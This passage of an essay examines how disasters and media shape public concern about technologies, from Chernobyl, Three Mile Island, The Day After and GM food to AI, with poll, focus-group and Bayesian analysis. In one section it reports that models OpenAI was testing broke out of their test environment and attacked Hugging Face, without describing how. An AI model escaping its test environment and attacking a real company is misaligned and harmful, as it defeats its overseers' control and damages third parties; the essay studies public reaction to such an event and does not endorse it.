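Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, argue that politics explains national reactions to the Chernobyl accident better than radiation does. They counted protests in four countries and found a surge in West Germany, a small increase in France and Switzerland, and no increase in the Netherlands. German campaigners were already fighting a nuclear reprocessing plant in Bavaria, where 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month before the accident, and the country's main opposition party supported them. The Dutch government quickly postponed a decision on new power stations, so protesters there had little left to oppose.

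The two papers' findings conflict less than they seem to, because one paper measures opinions and the other measures protests. Opposition to nuclear power rose in the Netherlands too, even though hardly anyone protested there. The accident seems to have changed opinions in all these countries, with local politics determining whether people protested.

#### Who changed their minds for good

Hohenemser and Renn use earlier research on Three Mile Island to explain why part of the increase in opposition lasted. After an accident, people who had no opinion tend to become opponents and stay that way. Supporters may waver but often return to their old view if the accident doesn't affect them personally. Opponents become more certain. Opposition should therefore rise most where many people were undecided before the accident, and fall back most where people had already made up their minds. Polls were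 consistent with both predictions. In Greece and Yugoslavia, where the initial increases were among the largest, as many as 30% of people had been undecided.

If opinion on AI works the same way, an accident would have its most lasting effect on people who haven't yet thought much about the technology. That would fit the Harvard results, where the least familiar people changed their estimates most.

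Five years after Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident in history, public opinion of nuclear power in some European countries had returned to where it was before 1986. Physics World reports that the historian Spencer Weart even argues that the worst accidents eventually reduced public concern. He thinks people's fear of reactors was partly a displaced fear of nuclear war, which faded as the Cold War ended. The end of the Cold War overlapped with the aftermath of Chernobyl, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline in concern was due to each.

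Bisconti (2021), in *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, reports that Americans became more confident in their own nuclear plants after Chernobyl. Within a week, the American nuclear industry was running advertisements explaining that the Soviet plant had no containment, the thick shell of steel and concrete that had kept the Three Mile Island accident inside the building. In May 1986, 66% of Americans recalled hearing about differences between Soviet and American plants. Opposition to nuclear power still rose slightly in the United States. Bisconti also had reason to think well of the industry's messages, since she helped develop them. But her explanation makes sense, because learning why the Soviet reactor exploded also gave people a reason to think that American reactors would not.

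In 50 interviews Bisconti's team did overnight, the message about containment was one of the two most convincing. Most people did not believe the true message that the fuel in American plants could not explode. A specific account of how a safeguard works may reassure people more than a flat statement that nothing can go wrong.

### A famous film with small effects

*The Day After* suggests that vividness is not enough to raise concern, though people have credited the film ever since with changing minds about nuclear weapons. ABC broadcast it in November 1983, and it showed a nuclear attack on Kansas and its aftermath. According to a master's thesis by Powell, 100 million people watched it, a record for a made-for-television film. A national teachers' union advised parents not to let children watch alone. President Reagan saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him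 "greatly depressed".

William Adams and his colleagues questioned Americans just before and just after the broadcast, and found so little change in their opinions that they subtitled their 1986 article *The Unexpected Results of a Televised Drama*. According to Powell, public expectation of nuclear war had already peaked in 1982, a year before the film.

One likely reason the film changed few opinions is that viewers already knew nuclear war would be terrible. The film gave them pictures but few new facts, and much of the public had been debating nuclear weapons for years. Polls taken within days would also miss slower effects, such as those of people continuing to discuss the film in classrooms and arguments. The film also depressed a president, which may have mattered more than its failure to change the opinions of millions of voters.

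Campaigners against AI risk sometimes want a film like *The Day After* about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues treat the film as an exception to their rule that distant catastrophes don't move people, but judging by the polls, it may not have moved people much either. A film about an AI takeover would have a different audience, though, because many people find that danger implausible, whereas nuclear war was already familiar.

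### How Europeans turned against modified food

Concern can also grow without any disaster. In 1996, British supermarkets began selling clearly labelled purée made from genetically modified tomatoes, and it sold well. Over the next three years, support for genetically modified food fell in most European Union countries, according to Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. By 2010, opponents outnumbered supporters by about three to one, although nobody had shown that the food on sale had made anyone ill.

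Europeans remained much more favourable to medicines made with similar methods, so this was not a general fear of gene technology. Patients can see the benefit of a new medicine, but the first modified crops mostly benefited farmers. People who see little benefit in a technology tend to rate its risks higher, as the experiments on affect showed.

Several events may have contributed to European concern about genetically modified food. In March 1996, the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people, after years of promising that beef was safe. Later that year, American soya beans arrived in Europe with modified and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers couldn't easily avoid the modified ones. In 1998, the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that modified potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory. Other scientists criticised his experiment,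 and newspapers covered the dispute for months.

The beef scandal gave people a reason to doubt officials who told them that food was safe, even though it didn't involve genetic modification. Disasters may raise concern about an unrelated technology if the same institutions are in charge of both. But this effect was easier to explain afterwards than it would have been to predict, and so much else happened between 1996 and 1999 that polls can't isolate it. Americans ate the same crops with far less protest, so the properties of the food can't be the whole explanation either.

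### A real incident in the focus groups

According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked a real company, Hugging Face. Many people called this a "warning shot", an accident that shows a danger is real before that danger causes a catastrophe.

Engagious was testing messages about AI at the time. In its dial tests, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. The groups consisted of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In late July, the script relied on the warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which conservatives found unconvincing.

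For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three men with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. People who might have dismissed a takeover as science fiction now talked about *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* as if the films had some truth in them. Engagious reports that catastrophe had become plausible to conservatives as well as liberals. The consultancy hadn't expected to need a real example, so it wasn't just confirming its own expectations.

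This evidence is still weak. Focus groups usually have about ten members, and Engagious doesn't give the size of its groups or any scores. It also changed other parts of the script. In August it added an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood, which may have made sceptics less resistant and would explain why they mentioned so many films. It also replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber, which people had responded to poorly in July, with the argument that AI is dehumanising, which they liked better. People who agreed with the earlier parts of the script may have been readier to accept the part about catastrophe.

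The result is still plausible. A warning from Altman persuades only people who trust him, and conservatives had little reason to. But they could judge a story about a break-in for themselves, as long as they believed it had happened. No party had yet made the incident its own issue, so conservatives could find it alarming without siding with liberals.

A persuasive story can't raise concern among people who never hear it. About two months after OpenAI's announcement, conservatives across the country were no more worried about AI ending humanity than they had been in 2023, according to YouGov's polls. If the incident had affected them as strongly as it affected conservatives in the focus groups, their concern should have risen. The simplest explanation is that most of them, like most of the participants, knew nothing about it. Three Mile Island, by contrast, got so much coverage on the evening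 news that Americans could hardly miss it.

Participants in the July focus groups supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks, so the incident may affect people's fears more than their views on government policy.

### Whether events teach people or only frighten them

An accident can raise people's concern by giving them evidence about a danger, or by making a danger they already knew about easier to imagine. A poll taken the next day would show more concern in either case, but the two cases differ in whether the concern is justified and how long it should last.

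As with experts' warnings, how much an event should teach someone depends on how surprising it would be if the technology were safe. To take invented numbers, suppose Carol, the launderette owner, thinks there is a 10% chance that AI companies will be unable to control their most advanced systems. She believes that an incident like the one at Hugging Face would have a 60% chance of happening by now if they can't, and a 20% chance if they can. After hearing about it, she should raise her estimate to

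(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.06 ÷ 0.24 = 25%

This is a large change, but it is reasonable if her numbers are reasonable. If she thinks small escapes are just as likely in either case, because testers always push systems to their limits, she should not change her estimate. She also shouldn't treat 25% as the chance of extinction, since a system that companies can't control might do only limited damage.

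Slovic wrote in 1987 that accidents act as signals. A train crash that kills many people may cause little public alarm, because people understand trains and expect a crash now and then. A small accident in a poorly understood system can cause much more alarm, because people take it as a sign of worse to come. By this reasoning, counting the victims of Three Mile Island was the wrong way to judge whether Americans had overreacted.

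The polls suggest that events affect concern both by being vivid and by teaching people something new. After Three Mile Island, support for new plants fell when news coverage was heavy and recovered as it faded, while beliefs about safety held steady, which looks more like vividness than learning. Chernobyl looks more like learning, since opposition rose most where the fallout was heaviest and almost half of the increase remained a year later. The film *The Day After* was vivid but contained little news, and it changed opinions very little.

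In an experiment reported in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about harm from AI and said how concerned they were before and after. Every story raised concern, and stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than stories about large numbers of people. The researchers attribute the difference to vividness, though their write-up contradicts itself about which stories readers found more vivid. If readers had only been weighing the evidence, the stories about large numbers should have raised concern more, because many victims are stronger evidence of a widespread danger than one.

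Vividness and learning can also work together. People in the August focus groups had seen many films about rogue machines, so they could already picture the danger, but they had no reason to think it could really happen until the incident gave them one. Viewers of *The Day After* were in the opposite position, since they already knew that nuclear weapons existed and worked.

A survey could separate what people learn from an incident from how much it frightens them better than existing polls do. Pollsters would ask the same people what AI systems can do, how likely a catastrophe is and how worried they are, once before an incident, once after it and again six months later. If people had learned something from the incident, their beliefs about what AI can do should stay changed even after the worry fades. All three answers should drift back if they had only been frightened. Pollsters would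 need to start before the incident because people who have just been frightened are unlikely to remember accurately what they used to think.
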